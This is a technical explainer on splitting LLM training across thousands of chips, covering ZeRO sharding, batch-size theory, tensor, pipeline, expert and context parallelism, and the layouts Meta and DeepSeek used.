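A short calculation shows when the backward pass is long enough to hide the exchange. For a model with $N$ parameters, a chip that processes $T$ tokens per step does $4NT$ FLOP in the backward pass. An all-reduce of the 16-bit gradient requires it to send about $4N$ bytes. If the chip does $F$ useful FLOP per second and its network link carries $W$ bytes per second, communication stays hidden as long as

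$$\frac{4N}{W} \le \frac{4NT}{F}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T \ge \frac{F}{W}$$

The number of tokens each chip needs per step doesn't depend on the size of the model, which cancels out. With the roughly $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP/s that Meta got from each H100 and a network link of $5\times10^{10}$ bytes per second, each chip needs at least 8,000 tokens for the gradient exchange to take no longer than the backward pass. A batch of 16 million tokens is therefore enough for about 2,000 chips, each holding a replica. If the same batch were split across 16,384 chips, each would get only about 1,000 tokens, and the exchange would take eight times as long as the backward pass.

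### Sharding the training state

Plain data parallelism also wastes memory, because every chip stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced ZeRO, which removes the duplicates in three stages. Their main example, a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, needs 120 gigabytes per chip without sharding.

In stage 1, each chip keeps the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter for only a 64th of the parameters. It updates that share and receives the other updated weights from the rest of the chips. Stage 2 also splits the gradients among the chips. A chip needs the averaged gradient only for the parameters it updates, so the chips send each part of the gradient to the chip that updates those parameters and then delete their own copies. In stage 3, each chip permanently stores only a 64th of the weights as well. It gathers the rest of a layer's weights just before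 the layer runs and discards them straight afterwards.

| Method | Bytes per parameter on each of $K$ chips | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 chips | Data each chip sends per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharding | $16$ | 120 GB | $2S$ |
| Stage 1 | $4 + 12/K$ | 31.4 GB | $2S$ |
| Stage 2 | $2 + 14/K$ | 16.6 GB | $2S$ |
| Stage 3 | $16/K$ | 1.9 GB | $3S$ |

Stages 1 and 2 add no communication because an all-reduce already consists of a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. ZeRO puts the parameter update between these two steps. The reduce-scatter gives each chip the averaged gradients for its share of the parameters, the chip updates that share, and the all-gather distributes the new weights instead of gradients. Stage 3 gathers the weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and still needs the reduce-scatter for the gradients, so it makes three transfers of $S$ bytes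 instead of two.

In theory, stage 3 could fit the training state of a trillion-parameter model onto 1,024 chips, with 15.6 gigabytes on each. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues had built only the first two stages, along with some ways to reduce the memory used by activations. This let them train models of up to 13 billion parameters without splitting individual layers between chips, while PyTorch's ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory at 1.4 billion. On a 60-billion-parameter model, going from 64 to 400 GPUs increased the speed by a larger factor than the number of GPUs, because sharding freed enough memory for each GPU to process more examples at once.

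PyTorch's version of stage 3 is Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). It handles the model in groups of layers and can fetch the next group's weights while the chip computes with the current group. A hybrid variant shards the state within each set of well-connected chips, so every set holds a full copy and the frequent gathering of weights uses only fast links.

Sharding solves the memory problem but makes the communication problem slightly worse. Spread over 16,384 chips, the training state of Llama 3 405B would take up only 0.4 gigabytes per chip. But with stage 3 across the whole cluster, each chip would send about 2.4 terabytes per step. At 50 gigabytes per second this would take 49 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the arithmetic. Larger batches would help, since they add arithmetic to each step without adding communication.

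### Large batches and the learning rate

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook showed that an image network could train well with a very large batch, at a time when many researchers doubted that networks could. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour on 256 GPUs, with a batch of 8,192 images, or 32 per GPU. The network was as accurate as one trained with a batch of 256.

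Goyal and colleagues made large batches work by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Several small steps in a row use gradients from nearly the same point, so one step that averages those gradients and goes several times as far ends up in about the same place. This fails early in training, when the gradient changes quickly, so they started with a low learning rate and raised it over the first few passes through the data. With Adam, theory and experiments favour only doubling the learning rate each time the batch size quadruples.

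Others soon trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 64,000 images, and OpenAI used batches of more than a million time steps to train a program to play the video game Dota 2. Nobody had a good way to predict how large a batch could usefully be for a new task, and *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) proposed one.

### The gradient noise scale

A batch's gradient is an estimate of the true gradient, which would take all possible training data to compute. In a very small batch, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch improves it a great deal. In a very large one, the estimate is already close to the truth, so doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic for almost no benefit. The gradient noise scale marks the transition. Its simplified form is

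$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here $|G|^2$ is the squared length of the true gradient, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters. The full version, $B_{\text{noise}}$, gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply, but measuring it takes a lot of computation. The two versions are equal if the loss curves equally in every direction, an assumption that McCandlish and colleagues call unrealistic.

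With the best possible learning rate, a step with batch size $B$ reduces the loss by

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}$$

where $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the reduction from a step along the true gradient. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of that. One ten times as large achieves 91%, and one a tenth of the size achieves 9%.

In data-parallel training, measuring the simplified noise scale takes almost no extra computation. The gradient of a batch of $B$ tokens has an expected squared length of $|G|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/B$, and the software already has gradients for two batch sizes, one chip's share and the whole batch. Suppose that ten chips process 100,000 tokens each, and that the squared length is 11 on average for a single chip's gradient and 2 for the average of all ten gradients. The two equations then give $|G|^2 = 1$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)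 = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the noise scale is a million tokens. Real measurements fluctuate, so the software averages them over many steps.

Over a whole run, the theory predicts a trade-off between the number of steps and the amount of data needed to reach a given loss:

$$\left(\frac{\text{steps}}{\text{fewest possible steps}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{fewest possible tokens}} - 1\right) = 1$$

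The critical batch size, $B_{\text{crit}}$, is the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps. The theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run. Since the batch size is the number of tokens divided by the number of steps, a run with batch size $B$ needs $1 + B/B_{\text{crit}}$ times the minimum number of tokens and $1 + B_{\text{crit}}/B$ times the minimum number of steps.

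Suppose a model could reach its target loss with as few as a trillion tokens or as few as 250,000 steps. Its critical batch size would be 4 million tokens, and its options would look like this:

| Batch size (tokens) | Tokens needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.25 trillion | 1,250,000 |
| 4 million | 2 trillion | 500,000 |
| 16 million | 5 trillion | 312,500 |
| 64 million | 17 trillion | 265,625 |

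Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens cuts the number of steps by 60% but requires 60% more computation. Increasing it from 16 million to 64 million cuts the number of steps by only 15% and more than triples the computation.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and games. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. It rose during training as the loss fell, and larger models had a higher noise scale mainly because they reached a lower loss. Following this work, Kaplan and colleagues expressed the critical batch size of language models as a function of the loss in their 2020 work on scaling laws.

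### Data size matters more than model size

Later experiments with language models suggest that the amount of training data is a better guide to the critical batch size than the loss is. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In their fits, a model ten times as large had a critical batch size only about 22% larger with the same amount of data, while ten times as much data nearly tripled it. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the point where a run needs 20% more data than at the most efficient batch size, rather than twice as much. By the 2018 formula, this point lies at a fifth of $B_{\text{crit}}$, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

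In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with hundreds of models, a different training recipe and the 2018 definition. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. When they plotted it against the loss, the points fell on separate lines for different model sizes. This contradicts the earlier view, under which a larger model should have a larger critical batch size because it reaches a lower loss on the same data.

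A small model trained on a lot of data can use larger batches than a big model trained on less, so it can make better use of extra chips. Bergsma and colleagues found that the small model can be the better choice for a team that needs to finish training quickly, even though it takes more computation in total.

The question is not quite settled. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, published measurements from 433 training runs, 178 of them with language models of 22 million to a billion parameters. At the same loss, models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale and critical batch size, as the 2018 theory predicts. That cannot be exactly right if the critical batch size depends only on the amount of data, because a small model needs more tokens than a large one to reach a given loss. But Aach and colleagues gave all their language models the same 20 billion tokens, while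 Zhang and colleagues and Bergsma and colleagues varied data and model size separately, so their experiments are a better test of which one matters.

### How well the noise scale predicts the limit

The 2018 theory assumes plain gradient descent, but language models train with Adam or similar optimisers. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues therefore measured the limit directly on OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. They took copies of a model saved at different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, adjusting the learning rate to match. They defined the critical batch size at each point as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller ones.

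The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The curve was much the same for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimates the critical batch size of language models, but by much less than Merrill and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Merrill and colleagues measured something closer to the largest batch that still trains properly, without counting the extra data it needs. For image classification, Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale overestimated the critical batch size, although most of that gap disappeared when they used the 2018 definition.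 The noise scale also depends on the learning rate, and in one set of otherwise identical runs, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed it nearly tenfold. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes newer software for the OLMo models, treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate. That seems right for language models, where it shows roughly why returns diminish but is a poor basis for choosing a batch size.

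### Batches can also be too small

In practice, very small batches do worse than somewhat larger ones, although the 2018 formula predicts that the smallest batch always needs the least data. For a model with 610 million parameters and a fixed amount of data, Bergsma and colleagues got a loss of 2.579 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252 and 2.891 with 8,064.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that allows for this. For $N$ parameters, $D$ tokens and batch size $B$, the final loss is

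$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{B^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{(D/B)^{\gamma}}$$

where $D/B$ is the number of steps and the other letters are constants to fit. A larger batch reduces the third term because the gradients are less noisy, but it increases the last one because there are fewer steps. The best batch size lies in between. In Schaipp's fit, it grows as $D^{0.57}$ and does not depend on the size of the model.

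The batch size does not have to be chosen very precisely. Schaipp estimates that batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5% of the computation. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that batch size mattered even less for a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens. With a suitable learning rate for each batch size, the loss varied by only 0.001 between 256,000 and 1 million tokens per batch, and by 0.004 when the range included 2 million.

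Extrapolating to the largest runs is much less certain. For the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3 405B, Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 20 million tokens, close to the 16 million that Meta used for most of the run. But a formula based on earlier work by DeepSeek, which Schaipp lists for comparison, gives about 100 million. On the main dataset, Schaipp's fit also wrongly puts $E$, the loss that no model could avoid, at about zero, which would mean that a model could predict text perfectly. The best batch size may also depend on the optimiser, since the newer Muon appears to tolerate larger batches than Adam.

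### Raising the batch size during a run

If the critical batch size starts low and grows, a run can begin with small batches and switch to larger ones later. Merrill and colleagues tried this on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They started with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled that after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Two comparison runs used fixed batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents. All three runs trained on about 660 billion tokens, including a final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero.

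| Batch size (documents) | Final loss | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 2.5486 | – |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.5506 | 75% |

The run with a growing batch had the lowest loss, but the differences are tiny, and there was only one run of each kind. The run with small batches did slightly better on a set of question-answering tasks. The run that used large batches from the beginning saved far more steps than the growing-batch run, and its loss was only 0.002 higher than that of the small-batch run. The gap between the best and worst runs was 0.007, smaller than the 0.01 that Merrill and colleagues allowed when measuring the critical batch size, so it would have been hard to distinguish these runs with their test.

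*Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) recommends waiting longer before switching to a larger batch. In tests with up to a trillion tokens, switching late in the run consistently gave a lower loss than switching early. Its theory predicts that as the amount of data grows, the best large-batch phase gets longer but takes up a smaller share of the run. This advice is for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of data. A company that wants to finish sooner has reason to switch earlier, because a small batch gives it less work to divide among its chips at each step.

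None of these schedules makes batches large enough for plain data parallelism on the biggest clusters. A batch of 16 million tokens split among 100,000 chips gives each chip 160 tokens, far below the 8,000 needed to hide the exchange of gradients behind computation. Even a batch of 100 million tokens would give each chip only 1,000. The system that Salpekar and colleagues built at Meta for about 98,000 GPUs therefore has only 10 to 20 replicas of the model, each spread over thousands of GPUs. Each GPU exchanges gradients only with GPUs that hold the same part of the model in other replicas, so each ring has no more GPUs than there are replicas.

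## Splitting one model across many chips

When one replica spans hundreds or thousands of GPUs, engineers must decide which part of the model goes on which chip. They can divide a Transformer within its layers, between its layers, among its experts or along the text it processes. The chips exchange different data under each method, so the best combination depends on the speed of the connections between chips.

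### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, showed how to do this for Transformers with little communication. A Transformer layer consists of attention followed by a feed-forward block. The block multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to every number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $B$. Suppose that one chip holds the left half of $A$'s columns and the top half of $B$'s rows, and another chip holds the rest. Then

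$$f(XA)\,B = f(XA_1)\,B_1 + f(XA_2)\,B_2$$

Each chip can compute its own term alone, and one all-reduce adds the two terms.

For a small example, let $f$ turn negative numbers into zero and take

$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -3\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 4\end{pmatrix}$$

The first chip uses the left column of $A$ to get $1 + 4 = 5$, which $f$ leaves unchanged, and multiplies it by 2 to get 10. The second chip gets $-3 + 2 = -1$, which $f$ turns into 0, so the two chips' results add up to 10, the correct answer. If the chips divided $A$ by rows instead, they would get the partial results $(1, -3)$ and $(4, 2)$. They would have to add these before applying $f$, which requires an extra exchange in the middle of the block. Applying $f$ first would give $(5, 2)$ instead of $(5, 0)$, and a final answer of 18.

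In the backward pass, both chips start with the same gradient for the block's output, so each can work back through its part of $B$ and $A$ without communicating. But both chips used $X$, so its gradient is the sum of their two contributions, and adding them takes another all-reduce. For attention, each chip takes some of the heads, which also needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. Each layer therefore needs four all-reduces.

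For $b$ sequences of $s$ tokens and a model of width $h$ split over $t$ chips, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, put the traffic per chip and layer at

$$8\,bsh\,\frac{t-1}{t}\ \text{numbers}$$

With Llama 3 405B on eight chips and one sequence of 8,192 tokens, this comes to 940 million numbers, or 1.9 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Sending them takes 4 milliseconds over the H100's NVLink, but 38 milliseconds over the network between servers. At the speed Meta achieved, the layer's arithmetic takes each chip about 49 milliseconds. The chips can't easily do other computation during the exchange, because the next operation needs the sum.

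Using more chips reduces the time spent on arithmetic but not the time spent exchanging data. With 16 chips in two servers, the arithmetic would take 25 milliseconds and the exchange would take 40 if it ran at the speed of the slower links between servers. Splitting the matrices among more chips also makes each piece smaller, and GPUs multiply small matrices less efficiently. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recommend using tensor parallelism only among GPUs in the same server.

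### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers, called a stage, to each chip or group of chips. A stage sends its activations to the next stage in the forward pass and receives gradients of the same size in the backward pass. For Llama 3 405B, each transfer is 268 megabytes per sequence, while tensor parallelism within a stage of eight layers requires each chip to send 15 gigabytes per sequence.

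Pipelines suit slow links because they send so little data between chips. In *GPipe*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) trained a 24-layer Transformer on GPUs without NVLink, and training was 3.3 times as fast on eight chips as on two.

The drawback is that if the whole batch moves through the stages in one piece, only one stage works at a time and the others sit idle. GPipe cuts the batch into micro-batches, so the first stage can start on the second micro-batch while the second stage processes the first. The chips add up the gradients from all the micro-batches and update the parameters once at the end, so splitting the batch does not change the result.

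With $p$ stages and $m$ micro-batches, the last stage has to wait for $p-1$ turns before its first micro-batch arrives, and the first stage waits just as long at the end. Each chip works for $m$ turns out of $m+p-1$:

$$\text{idle fraction} = \frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

For 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, this is $15/31$, or 48%. With 128 micro-batches it falls to $15/143$, or 10.5%. (Narayanan and colleagues divide the idle time by the working time instead, which gives 94% and 12%.)

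Huang and colleagues call the idle time almost negligible when there are at least four times as many micro-batches as stages. That seems too optimistic, since the formula still gives idle time of nearly 20%. In their tests with 32 micro-batches, a Transformer trained 3.5 times as fast on eight chips as on two, close to the formula's prediction of 3.4 and short of the ideal 4.

A pipeline therefore needs many micro-batches, but the critical batch size limits how many sequences a step can usefully process, and those sequences are split among all the replicas. Adding replicas leaves each pipeline with fewer micro-batches and more idle time.

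### Better pipeline schedules

GPipe finishes the forward passes of all the micro-batches before it starts any backward pass, so every chip has to store activations for all of them. In the one-forward-one-backward schedule, or 1F1B, a chip starts with a few forward passes and then alternates between forward and backward passes. Each backward pass frees the activations of one micro-batch. With 16 stages and 128 micro-batches, a chip holds activations for at most 16 micro-batches instead of 128, while the idle time stays the same.

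Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by interleaving stages. Instead of layers 1 to 4, the first chip might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10. Each turn then takes half as long, so the chips spend half as long waiting for the pipeline to fill and drain. Giving each chip $v$ groups of layers divides the idle time by $v$ but multiplies the traffic between stages by $v$. Interleaving made training up to 10% faster in their tests.

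Zero-bubble schedules, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, separate the backward pass's two matrix products, one of which gives the input gradients and the other the weight gradients. A chip computes the input gradients immediately because the preceding stage is waiting for them. The weight gradients aren't needed until the end of the step, so the chip can compute them when it would otherwise be idle.

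The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives formulas for the idle time of 1F1B and of one zero-bubble schedule. In the table below, $F$ is the time for a forward pass through one stage, $B$ is the time for the whole backward pass through that stage, and $W$ is the part of $B$ spent on weight gradients. The percentages assume $F = 1$, $B = 2$, $W = 1$, 16 stages and 128 micro-batches.

| Schedule | Idle time per chip | Idle fraction |
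|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | $(p-1)(F+B)$ | 10.5% |
| 1F1B with two groups of layers per chip | $(p-1)(F+B)/2$ | 5.5% |
| Zero-bubble | $(p-1)(F+B-2W)$ | 3.8% |

Despite its name, this zero-bubble schedule still leaves a third of the idle time of 1F1B.

### Expert parallelism

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in most layers with many smaller blocks called experts. A small matrix called the router gives each expert a score for each token. The token goes only to the experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer. Each token uses eight of them, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion.

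Such a model needs many chips to hold its parameters, but each token requires little arithmetic, so it is hard to keep the chips busy. Tensor parallelism would cut the experts' small matrices into even smaller ones. Expert parallelism instead keeps each expert whole and puts different experts on different chips. The chips then exchange tokens through an all-to-all, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip. A second all-to-all returns the experts' results.

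With $T$ tokens on each chip, $k$ experts per token and a group of $E$ chips, each chip sends about $Tkh(E-1)/E$ numbers in each exchange, where $h$ is the model's width. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and sends each token to 8 experts, so with 4,096 tokens per chip and a group of 64 chips, each chip sends about 231 million numbers. Even at one byte per number, this takes almost 5 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The model has 58 mixture-of-experts layers with two exchanges each, so a forward pass needs 116 exchanges, and the backward pass needs another 116.

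Exchanging tokens between chips takes much longer if the tokens have to leave the server. In NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a standard all-to-all for a layer of this size took 1.3 milliseconds among the eight H100s of one server, 5.8 among 16 H100s and 9.2 among 64. On the GB200, where NVLink connects 72 GPUs, it rose only from 0.74 milliseconds with eight chips to 0.93 with 64. Before any optimisation, these exchanges take about 20% of training time if they stay on NVLink and 40 to 60% if they cross between servers.

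One improvement is to send a token across the network only once when it is routed to several experts in the same server, and let the GPUs there share it over NVLink. NVIDIA's routine for this cut the exchange time on 64 H100s to 4.6 milliseconds. Another improvement is to process two micro-batches at once, so that one computes while the other communicates. With both kinds of improvement, the share of time that DeepSeek-V3's training on H100s spent waiting for these exchanges fell below 5%. But the overlap made matrix multiplication roughly 20% less efficient, because part of each GPU had to handle the communication.

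*Piper* (2026) adds pipeline parallelism to expert parallelism to reduce the delays caused by large all-to-all exchanges. When the number of GPUs doubled from 512 to 1,024 and the model grew from 862 billion to 1.7 trillion parameters, the speed per GPU fell only from 39 to 33 trillion FLOP/s.

Expert parallelism also suffers from uneven loads. The router picks experts based on the token, so some experts receive more tokens than others, and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. If the average chip receives 1,000 tokens and the busiest 1,500, the chips waste a third of their capacity in that layer. The busiest chip may also run out of memory.

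The usual remedy for uneven use of experts is to add a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty can make the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek mainly used another method, adding a bias to each expert's score. After every step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects only the choice of experts, not the weights of their outputs. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence. Some systems skip tokens when an expert is full, but DeepSeek did not have to skip any.

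### Context parallelism

Activations take up more memory as the text gets longer, so context parallelism divides each sequence among several chips. Most of a Transformer's operations treat every token separately and need no communication between chips. Attention does, because a token needs two lists of numbers from each earlier token, a key for computing the score and a value to average. *WLB-LLM* (2025) describes two ways to share these lists. The chips can pass keys and values around a ring while they compute, or collect all of them at the start with an all-gather.

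In causal attention, later tokens require more computation because they attend to more text. If four chips each took a quarter of the sequence, the last would do seven times as much attention arithmetic as the first. Meta cut the sequence into twice as many pieces as chips and paired pieces from opposite ends. With four chips, the first gets pieces 1 and 8, the second gets 2 and 7, and so on, so each chip does the same amount of work.

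Meta used the all-gather, although the chips have to wait for it, because it simplifies blocking attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence. The wait is also short, because Llama 3 405B has only eight sets of keys and values for its 128 attention heads. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, each chip needs 67 megabytes of keys and values per layer. Receiving them takes a little over a millisecond, while the attention arithmetic in the forward pass takes roughly 11 milliseconds.

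NVIDIA recommends context parallelism for sequences of at least 8,000 tokens. Below 4,000, it usually adds more time than it saves. *ByteScale* (2025) describes training with sequences of about 2 million tokens on more than 12,000 GPUs.

### Recomputing activations

The simplest way to save memory by recomputing activations is to store only each layer's input and rerun the layer's forward pass during the backward pass to recover the other activations. This raises compute by about 33%, from the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8.

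The chip does not have to save the input to every layer. Narayanan and colleagues give the memory for a stage of $l$ layers with $c$ saved inputs as

$$c\,A_{\text{input}} + \frac{l}{c}\,A_{\text{inside}}$$

where $A_{\text{input}}$ is the size of a layer's input and $A_{\text{inside}}$ the size of all the activations inside it. Saving fewer inputs means that the chip has to recompute more layers at once and hold their activations together. The best choice is $c = \sqrt{l\,A_{\text{inside}}/A_{\text{input}}}$. If a stage has 16 layers and the activations inside a layer are 16 times the size of its input, the chip should save all 16 inputs. It then needs 32 units of memory instead of 256. Narayanan and colleagues found that saving an input every one or two layers usually worked best.

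Newer systems recompute only operations that take little arithmetic but produce a lot of data. For one layout of DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA calculated that training would need 199.5 gigabytes per GPU, including 131 gigabytes of activations. Recomputing three such operations saved 42.4 gigabytes and added less than 5% to the arithmetic. Recomputing everything would add particularly high overhead in a mixture-of-experts model, because the GPUs would have to send the tokens to the experts again.

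Recomputation also complicates comparisons of speed. Narayanan and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100 GPUs at 52% of peak speed, counting the repeated forward passes. The usual definition of utilisation excludes those passes, which would lower the figure to 39%.

### Llama 3 405B

Sharding the training state with ZeRO can also make a large model fit without tensor or pipeline parallelism, but it scales poorly. Narayanan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch size. Increasing the number of GPUs from 384 to 1,536 cut the estimated training time from 90 to 74 days with stage 3 of ZeRO alone, and from 84 to 23 days with tensor and pipeline parallelism.

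Meta combined several methods for Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists three layouts, two for ordinary pretraining and one for long sequences. Multiplying the four middle numbers in each row gives the number of GPUs.

| GPUs | Tensor | Context | Pipeline | Data | Sequence length | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 8,192 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 128 | 8,192 | 41% |
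| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 131,072 | 38% |

Tensor parallelism requires the most communication, so Meta kept it within each server, where eight GPUs are connected by NVLink. The 16 pipeline stages exchange little data, so they ran on different servers. Data parallelism ran over the longest network distances because its communication can overlap with computation. Meta implemented it with FSDP to shard the gradients and optimiser state.

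In the two layouts for ordinary pretraining, Meta split each copy of the model across 128 GPUs. Each GPU held 6.3 gigabytes of 16-bit weights and exchanged gradients only for those parameters. At full network speed, exchanging gradients and updated weights would take about 0.4 seconds per step, compared with 32 seconds for an all-reduce of the full gradient. The split also left enough memory to train on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations.

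The pipeline was harder to keep busy. On 16,384 GPUs, each replica processed only 16 sequences per step. With one sequence per micro-batch, an ordinary 16-stage pipeline would be idle 48% of the time, which would make 41% utilisation almost impossible. Meta therefore interleaved the stages, giving each GPU several separate groups of layers. With eight one-layer groups per GPU, the idle fraction would fall to 10.5%. Utilisation still fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384, which Meta attributes to the drop from 32 to 16 sequences per replica. A larger batch would help. Meta's was 16 million tokens, while *ByteScale* puts the usual size on a 10,000-GPU cluster at 30 to 80 million.

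The model's unusual layer count, 126, also comes from the pipeline. Sixteen stages of eight layers would make 128, but the first stage also handles the embeddings and the last also computes the output and the loss, so Meta removed one layer from each of those two stages to even out the work.

For long sequences, Meta added 16-way context parallelism, so each GPU again processed 8,192 tokens of a sequence. With the same number of GPUs, Meta could run only eight groups that processed different sequences.

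### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made with slower NVLink to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the slower NVLink affected the layout. In practice, the H800's NVLink carries about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with a nominal 450 for the H100. The tensor-parallel exchange that takes 4 milliseconds per layer for Llama 3 on H100s would take about 12 on H800s. DeepSeek therefore used no tensor parallelism in training, and made the model fit with 16 pipeline stages, 64-way expert parallelism, the first stage of ZeRO and selective recomputation.

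Each group of 64 GPUs spanned eight servers and held a layer's 256 experts, four per GPU. Most tokens therefore had to cross the network between servers, which carried about 40 gigabytes per second per GPU. Because of this limit, DeepSeek designed the router to choose each token's eight experts from at most four servers, so a token crossed the network at most four times instead of eight. Within each server, NVLink, which is about four times as fast as the network, passed the token to the GPUs that held its experts.

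Even so, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that each computes while the other communicates. It feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, which requires two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek had room for the second copy because each GPU held only a few experts. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later work showed that feeding from both ends is unnecessary and that one copy is enough.

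Zhao and colleagues report that a training step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.06 seconds of pipeline idle time. They put utilisation at 39 or 44%, depending on how they count attention. These figures look similar to Llama 3's, but they somewhat overstate how efficiently the run used its chips. They are based on the chip's peak speed in BF16, while most of V3's matrix multiplications ran in FP8, which has twice the peak speed.

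NVIDIA later tuned the same model for other hardware, which shows how much the layout depends on the network and memory.

| | DeepSeek | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,048 H800 | 1,024 H100 | 256 GB200 |
| GPUs connected by NVLink | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Memory per GPU | 80 GB | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | none | 2-way, attention only | none |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 8 | 4 |
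| Expert parallelism | 64-way | 64-way | 64-way |

On the H100s, NVIDIA's software grouped the same GPUs differently for attention and the experts, so it could split attention between two chips while keeping each expert whole. It also had to overlap the expert traffic with computation. On the GB200s, a group of 64 GPUs fitted within one NVLink network, so this overlap was unnecessary. The GB200s' larger memory also allowed a shorter pipeline. The main bottleneck became the CPUs, which could not start GPU operations fast enough. The H100s reached 368 trillion FLOP/s each and the GB200s 1,048 trillion. However, NVIDIA forced the router to give every expert the same load, so real training runs might be slower.

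### Larger runs

Meta has since trained a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters on about 32,000 GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state would fill the memory of 400 H100s, not counting activations. To fit the model on each replica's GPUs, Meta moved some of the optimiser's state to the servers' ordinary memory. Salpekar and colleagues describe this run and their 98,000-GPU system, which divides the work within each replica using tensor, pipeline, expert and context parallelism.

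A cluster this large takes up several buildings. The delay between two GPUs in different racks is 7 times as long as within a rack if the racks are in the same part of a building, 15 times as long if they are in different parts, and 30 times as long if they are in different buildings. Meta therefore kept each replica inside one building and let only the gradient exchange between replicas cross between buildings.

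OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published comparable layouts for their largest models, so the best-documented examples come from companies that release their models' weights.

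## Frameworks for programming thousands of chips

Turning a layout like Meta's for Llama 3 405B into a program takes a lot of work. The program has to place every array on some chip and make each exchange happen at the same moment on all the chips involved. Frameworks for large-scale training differ mainly in how much of this work they leave to the programmer.

### DistBelief and TensorFlow

*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes DistBelief, Google's framework for training neural networks on clusters of ordinary processors. The user defined what each artificial neuron computed and assigned parts of the network to different machines, and DistBelief passed messages between them. Some large models ran in as many as 144 parts, but modest ones gained little from being split into more than 8 or 16, often because many machines had to wait for the slowest.

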